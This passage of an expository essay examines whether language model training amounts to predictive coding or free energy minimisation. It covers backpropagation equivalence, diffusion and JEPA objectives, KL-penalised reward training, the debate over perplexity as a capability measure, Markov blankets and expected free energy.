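The networks also trained for just 100 steps, partly because settling took so much computation. The transformers needed 800 settling steps for every weight update, and the 32-layer networks without attention had 100,000. The gradients matched backpropagation's only when the activities seemed to have reached equilibrium. The experiment is good evidence that the gradients agree early in training, but it doesn't show whether predictive coding would produce a good language model.

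### What equal weight updates prove

If the conditions held exactly, predictive coding and backpropagation would give identical updates at every step. Two networks with the same starting weights and the same data would then end up with the same weights, and no test of the finished models could show which algorithm had trained which. The algorithms would still be different processes, just as two people can find the same square root when one looks it up in a table and the other makes repeated guesses.

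The equivalence results show that a network with local errors can imitate backpropagation, which is useful for understanding how a brain could learn as well as an artificial network does. Innocenti and colleagues apply this lesson to the brain, which they describe as much wider than it is deep. The process claim about language models instead requires the program running backpropagation to carry out the steps of predictive coding, and it doesn't. The program stores the hidden activities from the forward pass and uses them unchanged in the backward pass, so no layer settles on a compromise between its input and the correct answer.

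Predictive coding needs the settling phase to carry information about the answer to the earlier layers. Without settling, every hidden activity equals its prediction, so every hidden error is zero. In our example, strict predictive coding would then change the second weight by 2 and leave the first weight unchanged. Backpropagation is therefore not predictive coding with the settling phase left out.

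In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) list six requirements for predictive coding. They see a general consensus on these, but say a complete formal definition is still disputed. The system must have a hierarchy in which each level repeats the same task. Part of it must be a generative model that predicts incoming information, and mismatches with those predictions must drive learning. Different populations of units must represent predictions and errors, changes to connections must be local, and predictions must be probabilistic.

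A standard language model meets some of the criteria for predictive coding at its output, where its predictions are probabilistic and its errors drive learning. Its layers also repeat the same kind of computation. But the hidden layers do not predict one another's activity, the network has no separate error units, and the weight updates are not local. A proof that predictive coding and backpropagation are equivalent concerns only the size of the weight updates, so it does not remove these differences.

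Predictive coding and backpropagation would still differ in the order of events even if their weight updates were proved equal. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, by Song and colleagues (2024), emphasises this difference. In predictive coding, the activities first move towards values that would produce the right answer, and the weights then change to consolidate that pattern. Song and colleagues call this prospective configuration. In backpropagation, the hidden activities change only after the weights do. Someone could test for this difference by presenting an input with its answer, keeping the weights fixed, and recording whether the hidden activity moves. In our example, it moves from 1 to 2 in predictive coding and stays at 1 in backpropagation.

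This experiment is unnecessary for a language model, because the training code shows the result. It is much more useful for brains, where the learning algorithm is unknown. However, the size of the effect would depend on the network. In the wide networks that Innocenti and colleagues studied, each unit's activity changes very little, so the conditions that make the weight updates agree also make the change in activity harder to detect.

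The two algorithms can also differ in how well they learn. Millidge and colleagues report that Song's group found advantages for predictive coding when examples arrive one at a time, when there are few of them, or when the task changes. They attribute these advantages to the settling phase, which accounts for what other layers are doing and avoids redundant changes such as the overshoot in our example. Other work has found that predictive coding learns in fewer updates in some networks that are deeper than they are wide, but Innocenti and colleagues show that this advantage occurs in a regime that becomes unstable as the network grows. All these advantages depend on the two algorithms computing different updates, so a claim about language models can't rely on both the advantages and exact equivalence.

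### How far predictive coding has scaled

In his 2025 thesis, Innocenti wrote that deep predictive coding networks had been "practically untrainable" before his improvements. By changing how the activity scales with width and depth, he trained networks of more than 100 layers to classify simple images, with accuracy competitive with backpropagation. He thought the agreement with backpropagation could not explain this success, because it appeared at the start of training and then broke down in wide, deep networks. In a 2026 paper, he, Achour and Bogacz suggest that numerical errors in the earlier calculations may have caused that breakdown, and they find that the agreement lasts through their own short training runs.

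Predictive coding can be faster than backpropagation. In *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation*, Cardoni and Leroux (2025) found that one pass through the training data took about 52 per cent as long with predictive coding, on average, for three convolutional image networks, but 56 per cent longer for a small, fully connected network. They ran the two algorithms with different software libraries, so the differences in speed may partly reflect the code. Networks trained from scratch by predictive coding were less accurate than those trained by backpropagation, and the gap widened with depth. Cardoni and Leroux therefore recommend training a network by backpropagation first and using predictive coding to adapt it when its input changes, for example because a camera has shifted.

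The closest match between predictive coding and backpropagation on a language task comes from Potter and Rhodes. They used predictive coding to train a recurrent network on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. The network reads text one byte at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Its loss on held-out text was 1.865 bits per character, compared with 1.864 for the same kind of network trained by backpropagation through time, the standard method for recurrent networks. On English-to-French translation, the two methods scored 20.23 and 20.29 on a common measure of quality.

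However, Potter and Rhodes combined predictive coding with a much older technique called real-time recurrent learning. At each byte, the network settled its hidden state and one further layer, with the correct next byte supplied. This shows how to change the weights to improve the current prediction, but not how the weights' effects at earlier bytes contributed to it. Standard predictive coding for sequences ignores those earlier effects, which makes it poor at learning connections between distant parts of a text. Real-time recurrent learning includes them by keeping a running record of how the weights have influenced the hidden state so far. Potter and Rhodes also passed the predicted hidden state to the next step instead of the settled one, because the model would have no correct answers to settle towards when generating text by itself.

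The record for a fully connected recurrent layer grows with the cube of the number of hidden units. Potter and Rhodes avoided this growth by using a network in which each hidden unit's next state depends on its own previous state and the input, but not on the other hidden units. They showed that errors from a settling phase can train a working language model almost exactly as well as backpropagation does, but not that the method would work for a large transformer, which has dozens of layers and no such recurrent state.

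Gütlin and colleagues report in October 2026 that networks meeting the requirements of predictive coding had until then fallen well behind standard ones at learning rich representations. Their model, which learns from videos, largely closes this gap in vision. Each level predicts its future input and learns from its own loss, and gradients do not pass between levels. But the successful version uses a contrastive loss, which rewards a prediction for resembling the actual future input more than it resembles other inputs. Variants that subtract predictions from the input, as Rao and Ballard's network does, produced image representations less similar to the human brain's, particularly in higher visual areas.

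We can't tell how a model learns from the name "predictive coding" alone. *LPC-SM* (2026), for example, applies "local predictive coding" to long-context language modelling, but a network can have predictions and errors built into its layers while backpropagation trains all its weights. PredNet, an influential video prediction network from 2016, is one example. Gütlin and colleagues judge that it meets four of their six requirements, and local learning is one of the two it lacks.

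Commercial language models learn from trillions of tokens, far more than the published experiments with predictive coding have used. Innocenti and colleagues list training a large model to convergence, with performance competitive with backpropagation, as future work. On graphics processors, predictive coding is about as fast as backpropagation when the number of settling steps is close to the number of layers, but their transformers had 12 blocks and needed 800 steps. They think large savings are more likely to come from analogue hardware, where the circuit's physical behaviour would do the settling.

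## Reward training and other training objectives

Developers also train language models on objectives other than next-token prediction. Some of these, like the next-token loss, are exactly surprisals or free energies, while others only resemble them. Fine-tuning on instructions and good responses keeps the next-token loss and changes only the training text, so it needs no separate treatment.

### Predicting the data

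Networks that predict quantities instead of tokens usually minimise squared error. As with the temperature forecasts earlier, this amounts to minimising surprisal under a bell curve of fixed width, but the bell curve may describe the data badly. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll one metre left or right. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the midpoint, where the ball never stops. The network has minimised surprisal only within a family of models that cannot represent two separate possibilities. A next-token model doesn't have this problem, because it gives every token its own probability.

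BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is trained by masked-word prediction. The training program hides about 15 per cent of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts each one from the visible text on both sides. Each prediction has a surprisal, but these surprisals don't add up to the surprisal of the whole text.

Suppose half the texts in a corpus read "New York" and the other half "Los Angeles", so that identifying a text takes one bit. A model that reads from left to right has a surprisal of one bit at the first word and zero at the second. If the program always hides a single word, the model can infer it from the other word, so a perfect masked model has a loss of zero. The loss would also be zero if nine texts in ten were "New York", so minimising it doesn't require the model to learn how common each city is. If the program hides both words, the model predicts them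 separately, gives each a probability of one half, and has a total surprisal of two bits.

Diffusion language models, such as the 8-billion-weight LLaDA from 2025, solve this problem by training at every level of masking. They generate text by starting with only masks and filling in the words over many steps. During training, the program hides a random fraction t of the words and divides the loss by t. In the example, it hides 2t words on average. A hidden word has a surprisal of one bit only if the other word is hidden too, which has probability t, so the expected loss before the division is 2t² bits. Dividing by t gives 2t, which averages to one bit over all values of t from 0 to 1, the correct surprisal.

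In general, this average is an upper bound on the surprisal of the text. It is a variational free energy whose latent variable is the series of partly masked versions between the full text and the blank one. The two are equal when the model gives a text the same probability regardless of the order in which it fills in the words. Diffusion training is therefore a better example of free energy minimisation than next-token training, where free energy and surprisal cannot differ. But the belief about the latent variable is the masking procedure, which developers fix in advance, so training improves only the generative model.

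### Predicting representations

A contrastive loss, like the one in the vision model of Gütlin and colleagues, scores the network on picking the real continuation out of a set of candidates. With eight candidates, guessing gives a loss of three bits. A network that can always tell the real continuation from seven random ones has a loss of zero, even if the continuation contains hundreds of bits of information. This loss is the surprisal of the right candidate's place in a list that the training program put together.

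The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) in 2022. In these, an encoder network turns each part of the input into a set of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor network estimates one part's representation from another's. The loss is the distance between the estimate and the actual representation, so the method needs no list of candidates. LLM-JEPA, a version for language models, computes this loss on pairs such as a request in English and the matching database query, and adds it to the next-token loss.

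The network produces both the prediction and its target, so it can reduce the error without getting better at predicting sentences. Suppose the encoder represents two kinds of sentence as +1 and −1, and the predictor has no information about which comes next, so it predicts 0. The squared error is 1. If the encoder shrinks its outputs to +0.1 and −0.1, the error drops to 0.01. If it gives every sentence the same number, which researchers call collapse, the error is zero. Squared error tracks surprisal only if the data stay the same while the weights change, and here the data are the encoder's own outputs, which change with the weights.

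Developers prevent collapse in various ways, such as penalising representations that vary too little. In LLM-JEPA, the next-token loss also discourages collapse, because a model that represented all sentences identically would predict their words badly.

In JEPA, unlike in ordinary pretraining, one part of the network predicts the activity of another. JEPA is therefore closer than ordinary pretraining to the process claim, but further from the objective claim. Predictive coding networks also predict internal activity, but the lowest level of Rao and Ballard's network is the image itself, so the network can't reduce its errors at that level by changing what it has to predict.

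### Reward training as variational inference

Let r(x) now be the reward that a model receives for an answer x during reward training, rather than the true distribution of text. The reward can come from a program that checks answers or from a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Let π(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. The simplest objective is the average reward of answers drawn from π.

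In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe a problem with this objective. If one answer has the highest reward, the model that best meets the objective gives that answer every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the model has tried every possible answer. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which reward training made text less fluent or less varied.

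The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀:

J = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. To see what this objective does, define a target distribution

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β[log π\*(x) − log π₀(x) + log Z]. When we substitute this for the reward in J, the terms in log π₀ cancel, which leaves

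J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z depends on the starting model and the rewards, but not on the weights being trained. Maximising J is therefore the same as minimising the divergence of the model from π\*.

For example, suppose there are two possible answers, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The first has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. We choose β so that exp(1/β) = 9 (β ≈ 0.455). Multiplying 0.9 by 1 and 0.1 by 9 gives 0.9 in both cases, so π\* = (1/2, 1/2).

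Korbak and colleagues interpret π\* as a Bayesian posterior. The starting model is the prior, the answer is the latent variable, and the observation is that the model is "optimal", which has probability exp(r(x)/β) given the answer x. This can only be a probability if rewards are zero or negative, so we subtract 1 from both rewards, which doesn't affect π\*. The observation then has probability 1/9 given the first answer and 1 given the second. Its overall probability is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, so its surprisal is 1.609 nats. The model being trained is the belief q, and its free energy is complexity minus accuracy, as before.

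| Probabilities of the two answers | Average reward | Divergence from π₀ | J | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.978 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.268 | 1.609 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2.303 | −0.048 | 2.303 |

A model that always gives the better answer scores worse than one with no reward training. At π\* the free energy equals the surprisal, which training can't change.

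In one respect, reward training is a fuller case of free energy minimisation than pretraining, because the belief is a real distribution that training improves, and neither the complexity nor the gap between the belief and the exact posterior is zero by construction. But nobody observes that the model is optimal, since the theory stipulates it.

### What changes from pretraining

Reward training computes updates at the model's output in almost the same way as next-token training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the program calculates the change that would make a sampled answer more probable and multiplies it by the reward. If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and there is no divergence penalty, each step is an ordinary next-token training step on the right answers the model has just written.

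However, the model generates those answers itself, so reward training can't reinforce a right answer until the model produces it. If the right answer has a probability of one in a million, the model will produce it about once in a million attempts. In pretraining, documents supply the tokens, and when a document contains a token to which the model gave that same probability, pretraining corrects the model almost as strongly as it can.

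Reward training also minimises a divergence in the opposite direction from pretraining. Pretraining minimises the divergence of the data from the model, an average over the data, so it heavily penalises a model that gives little probability to something that occurs. Reward training minimises the divergence of the model from the target, an average over the model's own answers, so it penalises a model relatively little for leaving out good answers. Suppose the target gives two good answers a probability of one half each, and the model always gives the first. The divergence is only 0.69 nats in the reward-training direction but infinite in the pretraining direction. If the model gives both good answers and also a bad answer that the target rules out completely, the reward-training divergence is infinite however rare the bad answer is.

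π\* also differs from the pretraining distribution in that it represents a preference. The pretraining data come from people who wrote documents for their own reasons, and a model can be wrong about what they wrote. However, no source produces text with the frequencies in π\*. If developers double the reward for polite answers, π\* changes and the model is trained towards the new target, though only the developers' choice has changed. People may also disagree about the preference. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed with one another on only 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons.

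A reward for correct arithmetic carries information about the world, because the checker's verdict depends on whether the sum is right. But π\* is the distribution of what the starting model would write given that its answer passed, and it remains the training target even on questions where most answers fail.

### Training without the divergence term

Many reasoning models learn from pass-or-fail rewards. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some recent work drops the divergence penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, free energy loses its complexity term and only the accuracy term remains. The objective is then no longer equivalent to variational inference, because it has no prior.

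Pass-or-fail rewards also don't distinguish between right answers. Suppose the starting model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and two right answers 0.3 and 0.1. Any split of the full probability between the two right answers earns the maximum reward. With a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best model gives them about 0.75 and 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as at the start. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends viewing training with the penalty primarily as matching a distribution, and only secondarily as maximising reward.

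Stopping training early can keep a model close to its starting point without an explicit penalty. In the two-answer example, a model moving from (0.9, 0.1) to (0, 1) passes through (1/2, 1/2), and a developer who stopped there would get the same model as one who used the penalty. With more answers, the path may miss π\*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that PPO, a common training algorithm, also limits how far the model moves at each step, and that explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping early. The paper expresses doubt that the exact variational result holds for these implicit constraints, but adds that such results in the limit are only suggestive of what happens in practice.

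*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models trained with the usual penalty, or with none, got worse at Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and forgot some of their other abilities. Pass@k can differ between models that do equally well on a single attempt. A model that always solves the same half of a set of problems and a model that has an even chance on each problem both solve about half on the first attempt, but after ten attempts the first has still solved half and the second has probably solved nearly all of them. A penalty that runs in the pretraining direction, averaging over the starting model's answers, improved performance on both single and repeated attempts. The usual penalty therefore does not guarantee diverse answers, even though its optimum preserves some diversity.

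### Rewarding the probability of an answer

Some rewards are based on surprisal. *DARL* (2026) describes methods for questions that have a reference answer but no automatic checker. The model writes its reasoning, and the training program then calculates how probable the reference answer is given that reasoning. The reward can be this probability or its logarithm.

When the reward is the logarithm of the reference answer's probability, the objective is a free energy without any invented observation, because the reference answer is the data and the reasoning is the latent variable. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two lines of reasoning, which give the reference answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the earlier example with two causes. The average reward is −0.916. Its negative, 0.916, is the free energy of the belief (0.5, 0.5), while the surprisal of the reference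 answer is 0.693. Training can lower this free energy by making the better reasoning more common or by raising the probability of the answer after either line of reasoning.

Rewarding the probability of the right answer has a different effect from rewarding its log-probability. Averaged over the reasoning the model might produce, this probability equals the chance that the model will answer correctly, so rewarding it has the same objective as a pass-or-fail reward. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer on each of two questions, while another assigns 1 on the first and 0.25 on the second. The second model has a higher average probability, 0.625 against 0.6, but also a higher average surprisal, 0.69 nats against 0.51. It would therefore earn more than the first model under a pass-or-fail reward, on average, but less under a log-probability reward.

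*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this pattern in trained models. Models trained with log-probability rewards had good success rates and good perplexity, while models trained directly for success became worse at predicting the reference answers. The paper suggests that log-probability training keeps a model from being confidently wrong, while training for success concentrates its probability on fewer answers. Whether reward training lowers surprisal therefore depends on the reward, and the pass-or-fail rewards commonly used to train reasoning models do not reliably lower it.

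### Reward prediction error

Reward training often uses a quantity that looks like a prediction error. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

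Neuroscientists call the difference between the reward received and the reward expected a reward prediction error. In the 1990s, researchers found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire more when a reward is unexpected and briefly stop firing when an expected reward fails to arrive. A reward prediction error differs from a sensory prediction error because it concerns how good the outcome was rather than what happened. If a picnicker and a farmer in a drought both expect rain and find sunshine, they make the same sensory error, but the reward error is positive for the picnicker and negative for the farmer.

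Reward training makes a model do more of whatever earned a higher reward than predicted. It uses reward prediction errors to do this, but its objective is not to minimise them. A model that always failed would have no prediction errors, because its reward would always be zero, as predicted.

The expectation isn't essential. *Sparsity Curse* explains that developers subtract a baseline from the reward to make the gradient estimates less noisy. In the two-answer example, let b be the baseline and suppose the model starts at (0.9, 0.1). One time in ten, it gives the better answer, and the update to that answer's score is (1 − b) × 0.9. The other nine times, the update to the same score is (0 − b) × (−0.1). The average update is 0.09 − 0.09b + 0.09b, which is 0.09 whatever b is. The model would therefore move in the same direction on average even if the program predicted the reward badly or not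 at all.

Some versions of PPO train a separate value network to predict rewards by lowering its squared error. That network's training objective is therefore to minimise prediction error, but the language model has a different objective.

### More inference, or a departure from the data

Korbak and colleagues argue that divergence minimisation, not reward maximisation, explains why reward training works. They say that reward training without a divergence term leads to degenerate text, and that some methods that minimise a divergence but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well as the usual method. They connect this view to active inference, which also describes an agent as approaching a distribution that represents desired behaviour. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities, such as the finding in one large experiment that reward rose roughly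 in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

The argument looks weaker now than it did in 2022. If reasoning models can do well without the penalty, omitting it doesn't always ruin a model, though the decline in Pass@k suggests that some of the problem remains.

Rao and colleagues disagree, saying that a model changed by reward training is "no longer faithful to its training data distribution", and so has moved away from the goal of modelling the data. They also object that such a model uses the same tokens for its inputs and its actions, whereas in their theory of the cortex one network predicts the next sensory state and another chooses actions. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, likewise treats fine-tuning as a second process, because a pretrained model has no explicit notion of a question and an answer. He thinks the brain may run both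 processes at the same time.

The two readings are compatible because they measure the model against different distributions. Suppose the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in our example were the true frequencies of the two answers in human writing. As the model moves to (1/2, 1/2), its free energy falls from 1.98 to 1.61 nats, so it gets better at inference about a stipulated success. Its average surprisal on human writing rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, so it gets worse at predicting text.

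Pass-or-fail reward training counts against extending the objective claim to all of training. The claim requires the loss to be a surprisal or free energy of real observations, but the loss in this kind of training can be written that way only by inventing an observation. A defender of the prediction-error principle can reply that preferences are a kind of expectation, as in active inference, but the preferences here belong to developers or annotators, and the model acquires them through training.

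### How much surprisal captures

A recent exchange between two AI companies bears on how much of a model's ability comes from lowering surprisal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing models and setting safety standards. He describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and says that other methods mostly harness the intelligence this produces. The losses of 13 OpenAI models on held-out code, discussed earlier, come from his post.

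Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind Kaplan's argument, which compare pretraining loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

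| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss but differ by 22 points, and GPT-4.5 has both a lower loss and a lower score than o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

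OpenAI's losses support the same conclusion over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. The comparison is imperfect because the models don't all divide text into tokens in the same way and the held-out sample is small.

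Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the improvement in open-weight models isn't explained by lower pretraining loss. He fitted a line to 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each one's capability score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models. The estimate also includes the effects of other changes over those 18 months, so it doesn't measure the effect of reward training alone.

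We also can't simply attribute the rest to surprisal, because the training stages build on each other. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes pretraining as supplying knowledge that later training lets the model use. He notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but he is struck by how well it still tracks performance.

A model with higher prediction error can still be more capable. A model that gives its preferred answer to yes-or-no questions a probability of 0.6 and is right 60 per cent of the time has an average surprisal of 0.67 nats. A model that gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 and is right 80 per cent of the time is more accurate, but its average surprisal is 0.93 nats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more generally that a less accurate model can have lower perplexity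 than a more accurate one whose confidence has risen faster than its accuracy. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing one but could be arbitrarily capable.

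## Action, and which system does the minimising

The free energy principle is about things that persist, such as cells and animals. A training program can lower surprisal without being such a thing, so the system claim holds only if something involved in training has a boundary, keeps itself going and acts on its surroundings.

### A boundary and a habit of returning

The principle divides the world into internal states, external states and a boundary between them, called a Markov blanket. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A bacterium's internal states are the chemistry inside it. Its receptors are sensory states, the tails it swims with are active states, and the surrounding water is external. The formal requirement is that once we know the state of the blanket, the internal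 states tell us nothing more about the external ones:

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket).

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes how many systems with blankets can assemble into a larger one with its own blanket, as cells do in an animal.

The other requirement is persistence. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) defines a thing by its blanket and assumes that it has reached a steady state, in which it keeps returning to a limited range of states, as a person's temperature stays near 37°C. Returning to these usual states keeps the thing's surprisal low, because rarer states have higher surprisal.

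These requirements are weaker than they sound. Friston and colleagues allow the set of active states to be empty, so something that never acts can still have a blanket. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) point out that the principle also covers swinging pendulums. When two pendulums synchronise, we can describe each as inferring the other's motion, but neither can change its relation to its surroundings. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. In adaptive active inference, by contrast, a system selects actions according to the free energy it expects them to produce, as a simulated bacterium did when it learned to swim towards food.

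Kiverstein and colleagues also draw on enactive cognitive science, which explains minds in terms of how living things maintain themselves. In this tradition, an autonomous system is a network of processes that keep one another going. The network is precarious, meaning that it breaks down if the processes stop. For example, a cell's metabolism rebuilds the membrane that holds the metabolism together. The system claim is about systems like the bacterium. If pendulums also satisfy the claim, it is easy to meet, and meeting it shows little about training.

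### The dispute over Markov blankets

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* distinguishes two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for working with a statistical model. We use it to find which variables we need to know to make the others irrelevant, and a model with different variables would have different blankets. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be the actual boundary between an agent and its environment. Finding a Pearl blanket in our model of a system doesn't establish that the system has a Friston blanket.

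*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) adds that an agent needs to represent its own boundary to work out which changes it caused, and places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". By contrast, *The empire strikes back* (Ramstead, 2021) challenges the distinction between the two blankets and appeals to instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools. Seth and colleagues see a continuum here too.

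There is also a mathematical problem. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found two definitions of a Markov blanket in Friston's papers and proved that neither implies the other. Under the causal definition, the inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. The other definition is the statistical formula above.

Memory is one reason the causal definition can hold while the statistical one fails. Suppose someone indoors has watched a flickering barometer for an hour. The air pressure affects them only through the barometer, but their memory of earlier readings is a better guide to the pressure than the current reading is. The inside therefore carries information about the outside beyond what the current reading provides.

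The same thing happens in language model training. Suppose the text comes from one of two equally likely sources, one in which 80 per cent of the tokens are x and one in which 20 per cent are. If the current token is x, the first source has a probability of 0.8. Someone who also inspected weights trained on thousands of earlier tokens from the same source would be almost certain which source it was. The weights therefore fail the statistical condition because the network has learned from those earlier tokens. We could restore the condition by putting the whole corpus into the blanket, but the blanket would then be a record of everything the network has read rather than a boundary at a given moment.

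Biehl and colleagues also gave counterexamples to the original "free energy lemma", the step that rewrites a system's motion as a descent on free energy. Friston and colleagues replied that the principle applies only when a statistical blanket arises from sparse coupling, in which no state depends directly on all the others, and conceded that early versions had not made this explicit. They added that the lemma concerns the average internal state for each blanket state, and said Biehl and colleagues had overlooked this.

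Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, then tested the newer version on very simple systems, whose parts influence one another weakly and in proportion to their states, with some random noise. The conditions held only for a narrow class of these systems, in which influences across the boundary were symmetric, as if an eye had to affect light exactly as strongly as light affects the eye.

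They also object to the averaging. In one example, two variables spiral in towards a resting point, but if we fix one variable and average the other's direction of motion, the average points away from that point. A correct description of average motion can therefore be wrong about where the system goes. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too soon to conclude from such results that the principle can't model living agents, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet built the models needed to settle the question.

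*One person's modus ponens* (2022) offers a different defence that accepts looser boundaries. It argues that as systems gain more dimensions, essentially all of them have Markov blankets "in the appropriate sense", including "soft" blankets that are not completely sealed. This defence might cover a candle flame, whose matter is constantly replaced.

The defence makes the principle more general but makes having a blanket less informative. If nearly every large system has a soft blanket, a training run presumably has one, and so does the cooling system of the building it runs in. Nobody has shown that training meets the strict conditions, and the network's memory is a reason to doubt that it does. Asking what each candidate system does is more useful. Biehl and colleagues note that their criticism does not apply to models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy, so a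 system built to choose its actions this way would still count.

### Four candidates

The simplest candidate is the set of weights. During pretraining, text affects the weights, but the weights do not affect which text comes next, so there are no active states. There is no steady state either, since the weights start out random, move away from those values, and stop changing when the developers end the run. After that they persist whatever the network reads. If someone gave the finished network random characters, its surprisal would be very high but its weights would be unchanged, whereas a fish stranded on a riverbank would soon die.

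The network and optimiser together form a candidate system that responds to disturbances. If someone slightly scrambled the weights halfway through training, further steps would probably bring the loss back down, though perhaps with different weights. The system therefore tends to return to low surprisal, but only by learning, never by changing its input. The optimiser also does nothing to keep itself running, and the computer would carry out its steps even if they raised the loss.

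A finished model in conversation has something like active states. The tokens it writes become part of its input and influence what the user types next. If the user types nonsense, the model may ask what they meant, which tends to get a more intelligible reply. This doesn't show that the model chooses its words to make the next message predictable. The software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, without comparing the replies that different tokens would lead to. A clarifying question may be what people write in such situations, or what reward training favoured. The conversation also doesn't depend on low surprisal to continue, because the user can leave after a perfectly predictable exchange.

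The laboratory that trains the model is the most convincing self-maintaining system of the four. It monitors test results and sales, acts by releasing models and buying data, and can go out of business. But it doesn't try to keep the training loss low. Replacing half the C++ code in a corpus with fiction would raise the loss, because language models have much higher surprisal on fiction than on code, yet a laboratory might do it to sell a better writing assistant. If the laboratory minimises a free energy of its own, that quantity concerns its income, staff and reputation, and the laboratory uses the network's loss as one of its tools.

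Pretraining lowers the language model's surprisal, but the model is not the candidate system that acts to preserve itself. A system that also includes the developers is a better example of self-maintenance, but its purposes then come from the developers.

### Expected free energy and the dark room

An agent choosing what to do has to compare observations it has not yet received. In active inference, it does this with expected free energy, which *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes as combining pragmatic value, or progress towards goals, with epistemic value, or information gained. A common formula for the expected free energy of an action a is

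G(a) = −E[log C(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o, a) ‖ q(s | a))].

Here o is a possible observation, s is the hidden state of the world, and both averages are over what the agent expects to observe if it takes the action. C is the goal distribution, which gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. The first term is the average surprisal of the observations under C. The second term subtracts the expected Bayesian surprise, which is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change. The agent chooses the action with the lowest G.

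Suppose a hungry animal is in a dark room that has an even chance of containing food. It can stay in the dark or turn on a light. Its goal distribution gives a probability of 0.8 to seeing food, 0.1 to seeing an empty room and 0.1 to darkness. Values below are in nats.

| Action | Surprisal expected from its forecast | Surprisal against goals | Expected information | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 0 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |
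| Turn on the light | 0.693 | 1.263 | 0.693 | 0.570 |

The dark room problem is an objection to the free energy principle. Critics ask why an animal that minimises surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet place and stay there, since it can predict darkness perfectly.

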